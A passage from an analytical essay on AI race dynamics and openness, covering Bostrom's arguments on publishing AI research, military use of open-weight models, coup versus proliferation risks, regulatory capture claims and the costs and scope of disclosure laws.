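Neither model includes a regulator who could stop a reckless team, and both assume the teams can't make agreements. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which a lagging country stays out of one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact would need some openness so that the leader could check that the other country was keeping its promise. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up, but that a very hostile one may cut corners when it is close behind. In that case, the danger to everyone can fall once the laggard has caught up.

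### Bostrom on sharing the recipe

Publishing how to build an AI can affect a race more than publishing how good the AI is. Bostrom examined this effect in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, when OpenAI was new and still promised to share its research. He argues that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in chips and data, so more of them end up near the front. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ = *e* = 1 and every capability public, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%.

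His main worry is that the leader could no longer pause without losing its lead. Suppose that making a finished AI safe takes another six months. In a tight race, a careful developer that does this work may lose the lead to a careless one. The best open-weight models are only about six months behind the closed ones, so such a pause could use up most or all of the leader's margin over them. The same problem arises if safety reduces performance. A developer with a large lead could, for a while, accept a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, but a developer with close rivals probably couldn't.

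Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. But he doubts the argument of OpenAI's founders that many AIs would keep one another in check. He points out that competition among many humans did not protect the other human species that died out. If developers all copy the same published design, their AIs may also share a flaw and fail together.

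He is also unsure whom openness would favour. If chips are what limits progress, publishing algorithms shifts influence towards governments and companies that can afford them. If one last insight is missing, publishing everything else gives a small, unknown group a better chance of finding it. In a closed race, a group would have to make all the discoveries itself, which favours large organisations.

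On balance, Bostrom concludes that openness about science and code could increase existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. One reason is that openness makes a single world authority, or singleton, less likely. He thinks a world that can't coordinate may be unable to control technologies that favour attackers, such as cheap engineered microbes. Someone who fears permanent tyranny more than uncontrolled technology could accept most of his argument and still prefer openness, because a dictator who controlled a singleton might be impossible to remove.

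Developers could try to get the advantages of both openness and secrecy by publishing while AI is weak and stopping before it becomes dangerous, as Sutskever proposed to his colleagues in 2016. Bostrom thinks early openness does less harm, since the information would probably spread anyway before the final stage of AI development. But a developer that can become secretive later hasn't made a credible promise to share advanced AI, and OpenAI's later history fits that warning well.

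### Weights that armies can download

A developer can close a customer's account, but it can't take back weights that someone has downloaded. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has to discover violations and then persuade a court to act, which is hopeless when the user is a foreign army.

Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which were under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. They designed the result, ChatBIT, to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta said that the use was unauthorised, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was spending so heavily on its own AI. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors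 could use Llama.

ChatBIT is strong evidence that a licence doesn't stop a determined state, but weak evidence that Llama gave China a military advantage. The researchers trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogue records and didn't say in their paper whether the army had used it. Models of ChatBIT's size were also far from the best available. Meta's argument applies to releasing a model that is already old, but it wouldn't apply to releasing one ahead of anything China had.

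Chinese military interest has since shifted to Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks on its own. Arms makers have reasons to exaggerate, and the report is also weak evidence against open release, since the Chinese army could probably get DeepSeek's models even if they were closed. Open weights matter more to states without a strong AI company of their own. Their interior ministries can run DeepSeek or Kimi even if no American company would sell to them.

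The danger of misuse by individuals depends much more on which skill the AI provides. An AI that gives everyone good political advice can let parties compete on more equal terms, but if everyone has an AI that can help design a dangerous microbe, one murderous person may be enough to cause a disaster, and well-intentioned users can't offset the harm. Hacking falls in between, since the same model helps attackers and defenders.

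*Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of release based on a risk assessment, so that a developer could publish a harmless model freely and release a more dangerous one only in part. Delaying a release could also reduce the danger if defenders used the time to repair their software, as in Project Glasswing. But tiers would have little effect if a developer in another country ignored them, and whoever assigned the tiers would gain power over what others could use.

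### Access for one, several or everyone

Keeping a model closed to prevent misuse leaves its owner with an advantage over everyone else. Forethought compares the danger of a coup with the danger of *proliferation*, the spread of dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them. The two respond differently to the number of actors with access:

| Who has access | Danger of a coup | Danger of proliferation |
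|---|---|---|
| One actor | High, because nobody else can match its AI | Low, because there is only one place to guard |
| Several actors | Lower, because they can watch and resist one another | Moderate, because each is another possible source of leaks |
| Everyone | Low, because the plotters' opponents have the same AI | High, because criminals and hostile states have it too |

There is a good case for giving several independent actors access to the most dangerous systems, but each additional holder gives thieves another target. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each holder has an independent 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 5% with one holder, about 23% with five and about 64% with twenty. Three or four holders may be enough to prevent a monopoly, and a twentieth would probably add little protection against a coup.

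Who the holders are matters as much as how many there are. Five companies that all depend on one government's contracts might not resist that government, and five agencies under one president offer even less protection. An opposition party or a court could be a better check than a fifth company, but both may lack the computers or staff to use a frontier model, so they may need an auditor to use it for them.

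A coup is still possible even if everyone has access to AI, because a government has more police, data and chips than its opponents. The table applies only if the actors have AI of similar quality and can do something useful with it.

### Rules that protect incumbents

Large AI companies may support regulation because it keeps competitors out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes this charge in its collection of arguments for open models. According to one quotation there, some large companies would prefer not to compete with open source and lobby for compulsory licences on the grounds that AI is dangerous.

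The suspicion resurfaced in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an exemption from antitrust law so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace of development. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A longer version of the same report, The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as saying that such companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency". By 7 October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Koenig (2026),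 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Ferguson was objecting to regulation combined with permission to coordinate, not to disclosure. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that companies could already hold such conversations without a waiver. Coordination might reduce the racing that worries Armstrong and colleagues, since teams that trust an agreement don't need to cut corners to stay ahead. But it could also let the leading companies share information that customers, smaller rivals and the public never see. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained that a few companies with similar commercial interests would write the rules behind the waiver. Legislators who granted a waiver could require the companies to give a regulator a record of their discussions.

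A more direct objection to disclosure laws is the cost of compliance. Suppose writing reports and paying auditors costs a developer $5 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, but a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would have to spend a quarter of it. This is why the American state laws place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A company just above that threshold would spend 1% of its revenue, which is annoying but unlikely to drive it out of business.

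Revenue thresholds answer most of the objection, but they create a gap. A rich founder could fund an independent laboratory that trained a very capable model, sold nothing and used the model only for its own projects. Without revenue, the laboratory would escape most of the state laws' duties, even though the public might have good reason to worry about its plans. A law could close this gap by also covering developers that spend very large amounts on computing power.

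Some smaller companies also seem able to manage the costs of disclosure. AI21 Labs and Writer voluntarily disclosed more than OpenAI or Google for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, though their business customers may have given them unusual reasons to. Yearly audits would cost more than answering researchers' questions, so the Illinois audits will be a better test when they start in 2028.

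Ferguson himself seemed to think in August that the main barriers came from suppliers. He worried that companies with monopolies in chips, energy or construction could squeeze AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. He also said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. If he is right, exempting start-ups from paperwork will help them less than making sure they can buy chips.

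Licensing would protect incumbents more than disclosure would, since a newcomer without a licence couldn't operate. A ban on releasing the weights of capable models would remove the cheapest competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some disclosure helps newcomers instead, as DeepSeek's published methods probably helped Moonshot. People who worry about monopoly welcome that help because it adds competitors, which is also why people who worry about racing may dislike it.

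### Choosing what to publish, and for whom

The racing objection applies to information that reaches rivals, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by showing an unreleased model's test results to auditors and regulators but not to competitors. This works less well between countries, because a government that receives the results may itself be a competitor. Officials could also misuse the results at home. Bostrom notes that openness about capabilities would help a government see exactly when and where to take control of a project. This risk of misuse is another reason to inform legislators from several parties, as Forethought proposes.

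Publishing information is easier to defend when rivals already know it or would soon find it out. Once a company has released a model, competitors can test it for themselves, so publishing its test scores gives them little. Details of the training method would help competitors more, but they are less useful to citizens, who mainly need to know what the model can do and who controls it.

The misuse objection applies mainly to releasing model weights. An auditor's conclusion that a model has no secret loyalty doesn't help anyone build a weapon, though a detailed account of how to get past the model's safeguards might. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques almost entirely good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers can therefore publish a method for detecting secret loyalties while keeping the most dangerous models closed.

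These objections give little reason to keep secret whom a model obeys. A model specification doesn't show a rival how to build the model or how large the developer's lead is. Publishing one also takes little work, since a developer that trains a model to follow written rules has already written them. Bostrom calls openness about an organisation's values, goals and governance "generally welcome" because it should help projects whose goals many people can support. It might also reduce enmity, because a country would have less to fear from losing the race if it believed a rival's AI would not serve one leader's ambitions. In the table of racing risks, halving enmity lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 42% when μ is 1 and teams know every team's capability.

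Rivals would have to believe the specification, and a hostile government has little reason to take a company's word for it. The specification needs an audit, or it could become an easy way for the company to look trustworthy. It may also need some redactions. An enemy who knew that a military robot always stops when a civilian stands in front of it could use civilians as shields. Knowing that the robot puts a court's order above the president's would not help the enemy in this way.
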